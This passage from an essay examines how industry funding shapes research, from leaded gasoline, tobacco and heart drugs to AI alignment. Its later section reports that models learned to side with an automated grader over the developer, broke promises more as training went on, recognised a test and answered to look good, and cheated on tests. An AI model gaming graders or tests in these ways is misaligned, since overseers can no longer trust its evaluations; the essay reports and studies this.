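In the second version, called *biased production*, the propagandist pays for its own studies of the new treatment, done with the same honest methods the scientists use, and publishes only those that make the treatment look bad. Weatherall and colleagues asked how such a sponsor should divide a fixed budget, and found that smaller studies were always better for it. With a success rate of 60 per cent and enough money for 1,000 patients, the averages are as follows.

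| Patients per study | Studies run | Unfavourable studies | Surplus of failures in the published studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 17 | 47 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If the sponsor published everything, readers would see about 200 more successes than failures, however it divided the patients. A journal would be unlikely to print a thousand studies of one patient each, so a sponsor would choose the smallest study size that readers would accept.

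Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is doing this. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts at once. They know of no published Facebook study of a failed measure against hate speech. The successful measure might have been the company's first attempt, or the first to produce a good result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the second is more likely but have no records that would settle it.

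Adding independent scientists always helps against biased production, because the company cannot use their results. Even so, selective sharing is often the better strategy for a company, because other people pay for the research and the company's name does not appear on it.

Journalists can unintentionally slow the public's learning by giving both sides equal coverage. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to give balanced coverage of controversial subjects. Weatherall and colleagues simulated this with a journalist who reports one study on each side every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, because the studies supporting it were stronger on average, but they often moved much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two studies at random.

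Sound research can also distract, as the tobacco companies' studies of heredity did. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) use Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise and obesity to explain why this can mislead even a rational person. In their example, someone who is sneezing suspects a cold, then learns that the pollen count is high. That person should now think a cold less likely, because pollen already explains the sneezing. Likewise, someone who learns that inactivity causes obesity may reasonably blame sugary drinks less. This reasoning works only while the effect of the drinks is uncertain. If good studies have measured that effect directly, discovering another cause should not change the estimate.

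### Heart rhythm drugs

In Weatherall and colleagues' model, the propagandist does not change what the scientists believe. A reassuring consensus is harder to explain, because the experts themselves have to be wrong. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that a company can produce such a consensus by choosing which scientists to fund, and they use heart medicine as their example.

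In the 1970s many cardiologists thought that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would also prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed the idea in 1979, but warned that the drugs could make the irregularity worse and "thus threaten survival", and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged a drug by whether it made the heartbeat more regular. They could measure this in days or weeks instead of years, and for far less money.

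Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle, organised a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker said it was "unreasonably expensive" to measure deaths, and another argued against using Lown's system for grading patients by risk. Researchers who disagreed attended but were not on the programme. During the early 1980s Morganroth's measure became standard, even among researchers without industry money.

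In 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, showed that the antiarrhythmic drugs it tested greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Doctors had prescribed them widely, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that they caused tens of thousands of deaths, possibly hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth's methods in 1986 were much the same as in 1978, before he worked with the industry. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies funded him because of his views and did not change them. Several industry-funded researchers also helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which would be unlikely if the companies had corrupted them.

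The case for Morganroth's independence is good but incomplete. Winkle also took industry money, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Other researchers could see this, so money may have kept some of them from changing their minds. Comparing their early and late papers would not reveal that influence.

### How funding spreads a method

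Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers choosing between no treatment, with a true success rate of 0.5, and a drug with a true success rate of 0.45. Each researcher measures success slightly differently, so each finds slightly different rates. Some methods make the drug look better than no treatment, and the researchers who use them cannot tell that they are mistaken. Researchers also differ in productivity, from 50 to 100 trials per round.

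In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that one researcher leaves and is replaced. The newcomer has random beliefs about the drug but inherits an existing researcher's method, as a student might from a supervisor. The chance of inheriting a particular researcher's method is proportional to that researcher's productivity. Researchers never change their method, regardless of who funds them.

The company funds every researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. In the main simulations the margin was 0.03, so any method that gave the drug a success rate above 0.48 qualified. The company could therefore fund some researchers whose own results still showed the drug to be worse than nothing. Each funded researcher could run 20 or 100 extra trials per round, depending on the simulation.

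Suppose the company funds five of the 20 researchers, and everyone would otherwise run 75 trials. With 100 extra trials each, those five run 875 of the community's 2,000 trials, or 44 per cent instead of 25. They also have roughly a 44 per cent chance of passing a method on to the next newcomer. As more researchers adopt methods that favour the company, it has more people to fund.

Even without a company, the community sometimes chose the drug by mistake, and it did so more often when researchers' methods varied more. Industry money made this mistake considerably more likely, and more money increased the likelihood further. If every researcher used the same method, the company had no basis for selecting among them, so its money made no difference. Holman and Bruner got similar results whether the researchers communicated with many colleagues or few.

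### When independent grants make the bias worse

In Holman and Bruner's simulations, adding a public agency that funded researchers on merit made the community less likely to reach the right answer. The agency supported those who ran more than 75 trials per round. Half of the researchers would qualify without industry money, but nine in ten would qualify if the company gave them 20 extra trials, because they would need to run only 55 themselves. The agency therefore gave a disproportionate share of its grants to people the company had already selected. Something similar may have happened with the heart drugs, since many of the industry-funded researchers also held grants from the National Institutes of Health.

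The agency can correct this by ignoring industry-funded work when it judges an applicant's record. The community did significantly better under this rule. Applicants would probably consider the rule unfair, because it disregards research that may be sound. The rule is also hard to apply. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, point out that Holman and Bruner give the agency a list of industry-funded work, whereas real disclosures are unreliable, as those in social media research were. An agency can demand more from applicants than a journal's readers can, but it still depends largely on what applicants report.

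Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also object that Holman and Bruner's company knows in advance how favorable each researcher's method is to it. In their simulation, the company has to learn this. In each of 400 rounds, it funds some of 100 scientists, sees what they conclude, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results suited it. Half of its decisions are random, so that it keeps trying new people. Without this randomness, it settled too early on scientists who had given it a good result by chance, and failed to move the consensus.

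The company that learned this way could still keep the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when the scientists' methods varied widely, it could lead them to the opposite conclusion. This result answers the objection to Holman and Bruner's model. The objection did little damage to their example anyway, because the drug companies could read Lown's and Morganroth's methods in journals.

When a second funder chose scientists at random, the company could mislead the scientific community only if scientists' methods varied more than they had to without that funder. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest that public agencies consider awarding some grants by lottery, usually after screening out weak proposals. They did not compare random funding with funding on merit. In their model, both the random funder and the company could fund as many scientists as they liked, so the result may not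 hold for a small public lottery alongside a rich industry.

Both studies qualify the common view that a variety of methods protects science from bias. When researchers use different methods, they can notice one another's mistakes, but a company also has more methods to choose from.

### What the models leave out

In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Rubin discusses idealised models and treats Holman and Bruner's work as a counterexample to the claim that industry money corrupts science by corrupting researchers. This is the strongest use of the model, because many safeguards, such as ethics training and protection for whistle-blowers, assume that the danger lies in pressure on individuals. Every researcher in the simulation could comply with all these safeguards and the community would still become biased.

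A counterexample can show that something is possible without showing that it is common. Replying to Rubin, the philosopher Dunja Šešelja cites Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which mild preferences about one's neighbours can divide a city by race. The result holds under many changes to the model, yet institutional racism may better explain segregation in a real city. Similarly, a funder's selection could bias a field without corruption, even if corruption caused most of the bias in a particular industry.

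Weatherall and colleagues claim somewhat more for their own model. They say it has the potential to describe real events and that, together with the historical record, it gives strong reasons to think the tobacco companies' strategy was an important cause of the delay in regulation. The tobacco documents show companies using such methods, and the model shows that these can work. But neither shows how many years of delay those methods caused. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that smoking was part of the culture, even among doctors and legislators, and that the companies gave money to politicians.

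The size and duration of the effect also depend on how the modeller represents evidence. In *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, Schöppl considers the choice between two treatments too simple a picture of research. In Schöppl's simulation, 30 scientists exchange nine pieces of evidence that bear on a question in different ways, and a quarter of them work in industry's interest. When that quarter shared only misleading evidence, the community's average error roughly doubled for much of the run. The increase faded in the long run because the evidence was finite and the other scientists eventually found it. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, by contrast, a sponsor can keep producing studies that mislead by chance, without limit.

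Actual funding patterns partly match industrial selection. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that the companies' support was concentrated on a few authors, and that papers with industry ties had about twice the impact of independent ones, measured by citations and by mentions in policy documents, the news and social media. This difference in impact could arise because companies made the scientists they chose more influential, because they preferred scientists who were already famous, or because papers based on the companies' own data were more interesting.

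Holman and Bruner's model also gives its researchers no way to test whether a method measures the right thing, although they can compare results. Holman and Bruner's own example ended when cardiologists ran such a test in the 1989 trial by counting deaths, about ten years after Lown's warning.

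## Seven features that let a false reassurance last

Cardiologists corrected their mistake about heart rhythm drugs in about ten years, whereas the reassurance about leaded gasoline lasted about forty. Seven features help explain why some false reassurances last much longer than others.

1. *Concentrated funding*: one funder, or a few with the same interest, pays for most of the research.
2. *Control of access*: the maker controls the material, data or people that a test would need.
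3. *Control of publication*: the maker decides which results appear, and when.
4. *Shared advisers*: experts who depend on the maker also sit on the panels that advise government.
5. *Burden of proof on critics*: the product stays in use until somebody proves that it does harm.
6. *A coarse measure*: the accepted way of measuring harm is too crude, or the studies too short, to register the harm that occurs.
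7. *A price for criticism*: people who question the product's safety risk losing money, work or reputation.

Most of these features can arise innocently. A manufacturer may pay for research because nobody else will, and it has good reasons to keep strangers out of its factories. The three industries had these features to very different degrees.

| Feature | Leaded gasoline | Tobacco | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
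| Concentrated funding | Strong: industry paid for nearly all research until the 1960s | Absent: charities and public bodies paid for the decisive studies | Partial: makers paid for much of the teaching, but others could fund research |
| Control of access | Partial: makers controlled the plants and workers, but not air, soil or blood | Absent: anyone could question smokers | Absent: any doctor could follow patients |
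| Control of publication | Strong: sponsors could approve papers in advance | Partial: companies hid their own results, but most grantees published freely | Absent so far: most of Purdue's papers are still unstudied |
| Shared advisers | Strong: industry scientists helped to write an official review | Absent: official reports had independent authors | Partial: specialists with industry ties wrote professional guidelines |
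| Burden of proof on critics | Strong: sales continued until someone showed actual harm | Strong: cigarettes stayed on sale even after the proof | Partial: makers needed approval, but not long-term evidence on addiction |
| A coarse measure | Strong: doctors looked for visible poisoning | Absent: lung cancer was easy to count | Strong: hospital records could not show addiction at home |
| A price for criticism | Strong: critics lost contracts or faced misconduct charges | Partial: companies attacked critics, who had other funders | Absent so far: Purdue's papers may change this |

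The verdict "absent so far" is weak, because *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reports that drug companies in general have threatened to sue researchers who tried to publish unfavourable results.

### Why the tobacco companies could not win over scientists

The cigarette companies lost the scientific argument much sooner than the lead companies did. They controlled neither most of the research money nor the official panels, and lung cancer was easy to count. The lead companies had the advantage on all three points. The opioid makers had some influence over funding and advice, and benefited from a coarse measure. They won over pain specialists more easily than other doctors.

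Who sits on the panels probably depends on who paid for the research. Bero compared published symposia on second-hand smoke with two official American reports from 1986. Half of the symposium authors had ties to the tobacco industry, and none of the report authors did. The government could find independent authors because independent researchers had studied the subject. It had far fewer to choose from on lead. According to Needleman, Kehoe told the Senate in 1966 that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive", which was probably true. Legg and colleagues add that two employees of the lead industry's trade association sat on a national committee on toxic dusts, where they campaigned for weaker limits on lead in workplace air.

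The case of second-hand smoke helps to separate the effect of funding from the effect of a coarse measure. The tobacco companies used many of the same methods as before, and the harm was much harder to detect than it had been in smokers. Official bodies still accepted that the harm was real within five years of Hirayama's paper. Independent funding seems to have made up for the difficulty of measurement.

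A public agency or medical charity could have paid for a study of addiction among patients taking opioids at home, but few tried, since most specialists thought they already knew the answer. Concentrated funding is still probably the most important of the seven features, because it leaves almost nobody in a position to correct an error. Wider funding gives outsiders the chance to correct it, but they also have to suspect that something is wrong.

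The visibility of the harm may explain some of the difference in funding, but not all of it. A sceptic could argue that charities paid for research on lung cancer because people were visibly dying of it, while lead did damage that no parent or doctor would notice, and that public money in the 1930s might have bought more studies of visible poisoning. This is a serious objection, but the committee of 1926 already suspected that lead did slow, hidden harm and asked for public money to look for it, which never came.

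Punishing critics seems to matter less. The misconduct charges against Needleman could not revive the reassurance about lead, because other researchers had repeated his work. Patterson was more vulnerable in 1965, when he had few allies who could have continued his work without him.

### Who has to prove what

Rules that put the burden of proof on critics help explain how long people kept using leaded gasoline and tobacco. They cannot explain why scientists trusted one industry and not the other, because both products stayed on sale under such rules. Nriagu points out that Kehoe's version also set an immediate, well-advertised benefit against a distant, unproven harm. He quotes a 1975 claim, made in defence of leaded gasoline half a century after Kehoe stated the rule, that the search for evidence against lead had "produced nothing of substance".

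Regulators who lack data on a substance can restrict it instead of allowing it until harm is proven. In 1900 arsenic poisoned beer drinkers in Manchester, and the physicist Lord Kelvin led a Royal Commission to investigate. According to Howard's review of *The Polluters*, the commission had little data on low doses, so it refused to call any amount of arsenic in food acceptable. Britain imposed strict limits, and much of Europe followed. American fruit growers said that meeting these limits would bankrupt them. The US Agriculture Department then quietly tested fruit for export but not fruit for Americans. Officials knew equally little about the arsenic in both, but the limits protected only foreign buyers.

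Companies can also try to make the accepted measure coarser. Legg and colleagues describe a tobacco industry campaign for "sound science", which urged regulators to disregard any exposure that did not at least double the risk of disease. If an exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, it accounts for (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases among exposed people, which is half when *R* is 2. For second-hand smoke and heart disease, *R* is about 1.3, so the share is about 23 per cent. If 1,300 exposed non-smokers died of heart disease where 1,000 would have died anyway, regulators who followed the industry's rule would have ignored the 300 additional deaths.

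The rule had some basis, since small errors can produce small ratios. But a fixed cut-off takes no account of how many studies agree or how carefully researchers have ruled out those errors. The industry tried and failed to write the rule into European regulation in the 1990s.

A study can be too short even when nobody has tried to weaken it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss experiments in which people leave a social media platform for a few weeks. If depression or extremism builds up over years of use, a short break may not reverse it, and the experiment will then show little harm. Researchers also cannot easily compare users with people who have never used the platforms, because so few remain. Researchers studying lead exposure had the same problem when nearly every child had lead in their body.

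### Two published lists of tactics

Two earlier frameworks cover more industries. Both describe what companies do to influence science, whereas several of the seven features describe the conditions that let such efforts succeed.

In *Corporate manipulation of environmental health research* (2007), White and Bero compared the tobacco, lead and vinyl chloride industries with those whose workers develop silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. They applied an existing framework to company documents released through lawsuits. Their longer 2010 comparison added the drug industry. Legg and colleagues list its six categories as funding research, publishing it, suppressing it, distorting public discourse, setting standards and disseminating favourable findings.

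These categories closely resemble the strategies Bero lists for tobacco alone. Such a list helps people spot the tobacco companies' tactics in another industry, but they may overlook advantages those companies never had, such as Kehoe's near-monopoly on research. A heading such as "funding" barely distinguishes a sponsor that pays for a twentieth of a field's research from one that pays for nearly all of it.

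Legg and colleagues worked mainly from published literature. They collected 68 texts, 27 of them recommended by experts in corporate influence, and coded them line by line, starting with White and Bero's six labels and adding others. They identified five broad strategies across eight sectors, which they divided into 19 narrower ones and then 64 specific tactics. In their model, these strategies increase the amount, credibility, reach and use of science that suits an industry and do the reverse for science that doesn't, which weakens policy, prevents lawsuits and protects sales.

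The tobacco industry used all 19 of the narrower strategies, more than any other sector, yet it had less success with scientists than the makers of leaded gasoline or opioids. The number of strategies is therefore a poor measure of how well they worked, and Legg and colleagues do not claim otherwise. An industry may use more strategies when it is losing. Kehoe's sponsors had few independent studies to attack until the 1960s.

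The typology covers the opioid case better than the seven features do. It includes front groups, paid speakers, doctors' courses and press campaigns, which the features cover only if they affect research, publication or official advice. The opioid makers relied heavily on these methods to turn a few weak articles into common knowledge. The typology also includes changes to government rules. Legg and colleagues call Philip Morris the driving force behind the US Information Quality Act, which lets companies challenge the science that agencies rely on. Within five years, the chemical, food and fossil fuel industries were using it to dispute bodies of evidence one study at a time.

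Legg and colleagues also give priority to funding. They think the best remedy is to make industries pay into research funds that somebody else administers. Italy has done this with a levy on drug companies, California with one on tobacco companies, and Thailand with one on alcohol companies.

The newest comparison is Chartres, Apollonio and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease*. It draws on an archive of more than 24 million documents from six industries and sorts companies' methods into influence over science, policy and public opinion. Its agreement with the two older frameworks is weaker support than it looks, because Bero co-wrote both this comparison and the one from 2010, and Legg and colleagues began with her categories.

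### Cases chosen because they went wrong

To use a feature as a warning sign, we also need to know how often it occurs when a reassurance is true. We can't learn this from the three cases, because all three reassurances were false. If, for example, 90% of false reassurances and 60% of true ones came from fields with concentrated funding, finding concentrated funding would multiply the odds that a reassurance was false by only 1.5.

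The share of true reassurances that also have these features is unknown, but it may well be high. The maker of a new medicine usually controls the supply of the drug and pays for most of the early trials, and many medicines turn out to be acceptably safe. The reassurance about mobile phones and brain cancer has also held up, although industry paid for some of the research. The seven features therefore cannot show that a product is dangerous. They are more useful for judging how much the experts' agreement is worth as evidence, because a field where a false reassurance could easily survive would look much the same from outside whether the reassurance was true or false.

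The frameworks have this problem too, because Legg and colleagues included only texts about how industries influence science and so could not measure how common the same conduct is among makers of harmless products. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* later applied their model to the research body that Philip Morris International had funded, and called for tests on other cases. The most informative test would be on an industry whose product had proved safe.

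Lawsuits also determine which companies historians can study. Legg and colleagues found only 10 of the 19 strategies in the gambling industry and 12 in mining and other extractive industries, which they warn may reflect a lack of released documents. Bero notes that most industries have never had to open their files as the tobacco companies did. She expects public-health groups to stress evidence of harm, just as companies play it down, but these groups have less money for research, and far fewer of their documents have come out in court.

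Three cases are too few to isolate what made the false reassurances last, even with complete records. Seven features, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and the industries differed in many other respects. Nriagu points out, for example, that people choose to smoke but not to breathe exhaust. A measure is also easier to call coarse after someone has found the harm it missed.

The three histories provide the least evidence about control of access, because none of the industries had it in full. This may reflect how the cases were chosen, since outsiders are less likely to discover a harm when the maker holds everything they would need to find it. Chartres and colleagues give an example from PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals made by DuPont and 3M. By 1961 a DuPont toxicologist knew that low doses enlarged the livers of rats. In 1980 the two companies learned that two of eight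 pregnant DuPont employees had given birth to children with eye or facial defects. Eight births are too few to prove a cause, but an outside epidemiologist who knew of them could have looked for more. DuPont told its employees that there was no known evidence of harmful exposure, and the companies kept unfavourable studies to themselves for more than 20 years.

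## Who pays for, staffs and can check alignment research

Like DuPont and 3M with PFAS, AI developers hold much of what outsiders would need to run their own tests: the models, their training data and usage logs. They also employ many of the people best qualified to find problems in these. But anyone can test a released model to some extent, and much safety research takes place in universities, so developers have less control over their field than Kehoe's sponsors had over theirs.

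### A third of the papers, most of the citations

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 that had an author at any of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a public research database. It had none from Anthropic, so the team added papers from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites. They then used an OpenAI model to help identify the papers on safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts.

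The universities produced 795 of these and the companies 383, for a total of 1,178. Industry's share was about a third, far below its share for leaded gasoline.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. For generative AI research as a whole, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Researchers may cite company papers for their widely used models and methods rather than because their conclusions are more convincing. Even so, a student who starts with the best-known papers on alignment will probably read mostly work by developers' employees. Methods that suited the company spread in a similar way in Holman and Bruner's simulation, where newcomers tended to learn from the most productive researchers.

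The one-third figure covers only part of the field. Including all other universities, non-profit groups and government institutes would lower it, while including all other developers would raise it. "Safety and reliability" also covers subjects such as bias and privacy. The companies led in citations mainly because of their work on alignment and on testing models before release, so they probably matter more in alignment than in safety research generally. The count also left out one of OpenAI's most important alignment papers, on training models to follow instructions. Its 13,000 citations would have raised the total for all OpenAI's research by nearly three-quarters.

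Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect the harms that appear once people are using a product. A keyword search found topics such as misinformation, medicine and finance in only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers, so academics neglected them too.

The breakdown by topic is better evidence that commercial interests shape the research. The universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall. On misinformation and related abuses such as phishing, they published 53 and the companies eight, a ratio of more than six to one. On factual and coding errors the figures were 28 and 24, so the companies wrote about twice as many papers as their overall output would predict. Customers complain about wrong answers, which gives a company a reason to study them, whereas a paper on how its chatbot spreads misinformation mostly creates trouble. (These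 are small numbers, and a keyword search will misplace some papers.)

Counting employers also misses looser ties, such as old grants and collaborations, which were common among social media researchers. Many safety researchers move back and forth between universities and developers, and those at developers often own shares in their employer. Until 2024, departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned under OpenAI's exit agreements unless they promised never to criticise the company.

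### Money from outside the companies

Developers do not generally publish what they spend on alignment, so nobody can calculate their share of the field's money. Other funders include Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has supported AI safety research for years. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and two other philanthropies paid for the count by Strauss and colleagues, which is critical of the companies. Britain and the United States each have a public institute that tests models. For about 40 years, researchers who doubted Kehoe had no comparable support.

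Some of this outside money still comes from developers. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services both back the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund launched in 2025. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and some of that money will probably reach organisations that evaluate Anthropic.

Donors who made their money at a developer may sincerely want someone to hold it to account. They are still more likely to fund a group that wants better testing than one that wants the company to stop building frontier models, because they agree with the first group. This is industrial selection, and it could gradually remove from the field the people most inclined to reject a claim that alignment is solved. The extent of this effect will depend on whether governments and foundations with no ties to developers increase their funding as quickly as these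 donors do.

Studies with human participants can cost far more than computational research. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Most worked in universities, but the team recruited mainly at one conference, so this is weak evidence of where people in the field work. The researchers named lack of time and lack of funding as the biggest obstacles to studies with human participants. One had designed an experiment on how people work with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but could not run it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000.

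Independent researchers can therefore afford to run automated tests on a model, but they need a generous funder to follow its users for years. Only long studies of people revealed what lead did to children and how often opioid patients became addicted at home. Alignment failures may not be as slow to appear, and automated tests might catch many of them. But if a system gradually misled the people who relied on it, outsiders would have trouble paying for the research needed to show it.

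### What outsiders can examine

Anyone with an account can send a closed model thousands of questions and record its answers. Outsiders find many of the faults in released models this way, and the developer cannot easily prevent it without turning away customers. But testers see only the model's behaviour. Strauss and colleagues point out that a company's own app may include safeguards that are missing when another business connects to the same model, so test results from one may not apply to the other. Developers also have users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the model and the results of internal tests, almost none of which outsiders can see.

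Researchers can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. They can then look at the model's internal activity, retrain it and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later. The best open-weight models generally trail the leading closed models by some months.

Outsiders can therefore study most problems that come with greater capability soon after developers meet them, though the delay is longer for problems that first appear in unreleased models. They still can't use one company's model to check another's. Patterson could measure the lead that Ethyl had sold because it was in the air, but someone who examines Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, is studying a system whose training data and safety training differ from those of Claude or GPT. If Anthropic or OpenAI announced that it had solved alignment, results on Kimi,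 good or bad, would not establish whether the claim was true.

Downloadable weights also usually come from the end of training. A few non-profit groups, such as the Allen Institute for AI, release earlier versions too, but their models are much smaller than the leading ones. A researcher therefore needs the developer's permission to find out how a frontier model came to behave as it does.

### A study that needed OpenAI's help

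Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues had that permission for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Six of the eight authors worked for Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI models for deception, and two worked for OpenAI. They studied what happens when developers train a model using scores from an automated grader. The model may learn to do what the developer wants, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, watching the model doesn't show which it has learned.

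To separate them, the team trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader liked one style of computer code and the developer liked the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The team then gave both copies the same programming tasks and recorded the share of answers in the first style, *r*₁ for the first copy and *r*₂ for the second. The difference *r*₁ − *r*₂ measured how much more the model followed the grader than the developer. A model that always followed the developer would score −1, and one that always followed the grader would score 1.

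Stating the grader's supposed preference in the question would have been far easier, but Højmark and colleagues decided against it because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. They show GPT-5.5 recognising the test and choosing the answer that would look better. An outsider who can only send questions to a closed model has to rely on the method the researchers rejected.

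They also needed versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several stages of one training run, before any safety training. These showed that the model's tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on. In an honesty test that measured how often the model broke a promise, the difference rose from 16 percentage points in an early version to 78 in a late one. Only OpenAI had these versions. The team could check its method on open-weight models, including two that Redwood Research, another outside group, had trained to cheat on tests. So outsiders could have invented the method on their own, but could not have used it to find the trend in o3.

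A count of authors may be a poor measure of how much a paper depends on a company. Under the method Strauss and colleagues used to divide credit, OpenAI would get a quarter of the credit for this paper, but the main result would not exist without OpenAI.

Apollo had worked with OpenAI before, on the tests for hidden misalignment described in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). If it hopes for a third project, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. There is no sign that this softened the 2026 study, which calls the broken promises "a clear alignment failure". Unlike Kehoe's sponsors, who never did anything similar, OpenAI published a summary on its own blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which recommends auditing models for this tendency during training.

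On the other hand, the findings did OpenAI little harm. It had released o3 more than a year earlier, and the versions in the study had never gone on sale. An equally unflattering study of a model it was about to release would be a harder test of the company's openness.

Developers have better reasons to restrict access than the lead companies had. A model without safety training might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and users' conversations are private. Strauss and colleagues suggest several levels of access to records of how models are used. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The law would shield companies from some of the lawsuits that sharing data might provoke. This would help in studying harms to users, but a study like the one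 of o3 also requires access to models in training.

Companies can also withdraw access that depends on their goodwill. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that most social media companies gave researchers extensive data in the mid-2010s, and that several later restricted it. In alignment research, companies therefore have strong control over access to anything that happens during training, and partial control over access to the behaviour of released models.

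### Approval before publication

Scientists at technology companies generally need permission to publish. The best-known case of a company using this power is Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru. A later case is Google DeepMind, which published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, according to a count by Strauss and colleagues. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that the company had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI and made approval harder to get. Current and former staff told them the company was reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make its Gemini models compare badly with rivals.

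Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate motive, and it would explain much of the fall. Ethyl could not justify its veto over the Bureau of Mines study that way, because the study concerned only whether Ethyl's product was poisonous. But when one office can block a paper either to protect trade secrets or to suppress unwelcome findings, outsiders cannot tell which reason it had, and they usually don't know the paper existed.

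A company can also avoid collecting evidence that it would later want to suppress. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents that four Meta employees gave to Congress about children using the company's virtual-reality headsets. The employees say that Meta's lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on these children, and that the company deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions were to protect children's privacy. The lawyers' advice, if the employees describe it correctly, resembles what Brown & Williamson's lawyer told British American Tobacco in 1986. No similar documents about alignment research have come to light, but this is weak evidence of good conduct because few courts have yet had reason to demand a developer's alignment research.

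Developers publish some embarrassing results. Anthropic's reports, for instance, describe its models cheating on tests. A company that wanted only reassuring papers would have withheld these results, but publishing them may still be in its interest, since candour builds trust and finding a fault before release suggests that its checks work. Nobody outside the companies knows what happens to a result that would delay a profitable model.

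Some researchers are uneasy about relying on company papers at all. Bo and colleagues interviewed a policy manager at a non-profit who found it "very problematic" that people trust AI developers for having the best scientists. Another interviewee thought people in AI safety were probably prejudiced against traditional academic research. If that prejudice is common, university critics may need more than the freedom to publish, because specialists may pay more attention to papers that have passed a company's review.

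### Who advises governments

In 1972, scientists from DuPont and Ethyl helped the National Academy of Sciences review the dangers of lead. Governments that want advice on AI can avoid this arrangement. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who does not work for an AI developer, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence commissioned for governments. As with second-hand smoke, there are enough independent specialists to fill a review panel, though they must rely on developers for much of the evidence.

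The US government works more closely with the companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In an executive order of June 2026, the government asked developers for a month's access before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Howell's committee had seven months to study leaded gasoline and considered this too short to judge the long-term risk. Evaluators can test a model much faster than doctors can observe slow poisoning, but a month leaves little time to develop a new test if the first results look strange.

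In August the White House went over its framework for vetting models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House does not plan to publish it. This secrecy does not prevent developers from training their models to pass, which would be the main good reason for it, because they have already seen the framework. Their critics have not, so independent scientists will be unable to say how much it means if a model passes.

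### Who hires the auditor

On September 29, 2026, executives of six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor to assess it too, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

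The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also aim to convene their board committees by January 31, so an auditor hired in late December would have little time to find anything before then.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The obligation falls on the developer, so the developer will presumably choose and pay the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. Unlike the accord, the law does not let a developer back out.

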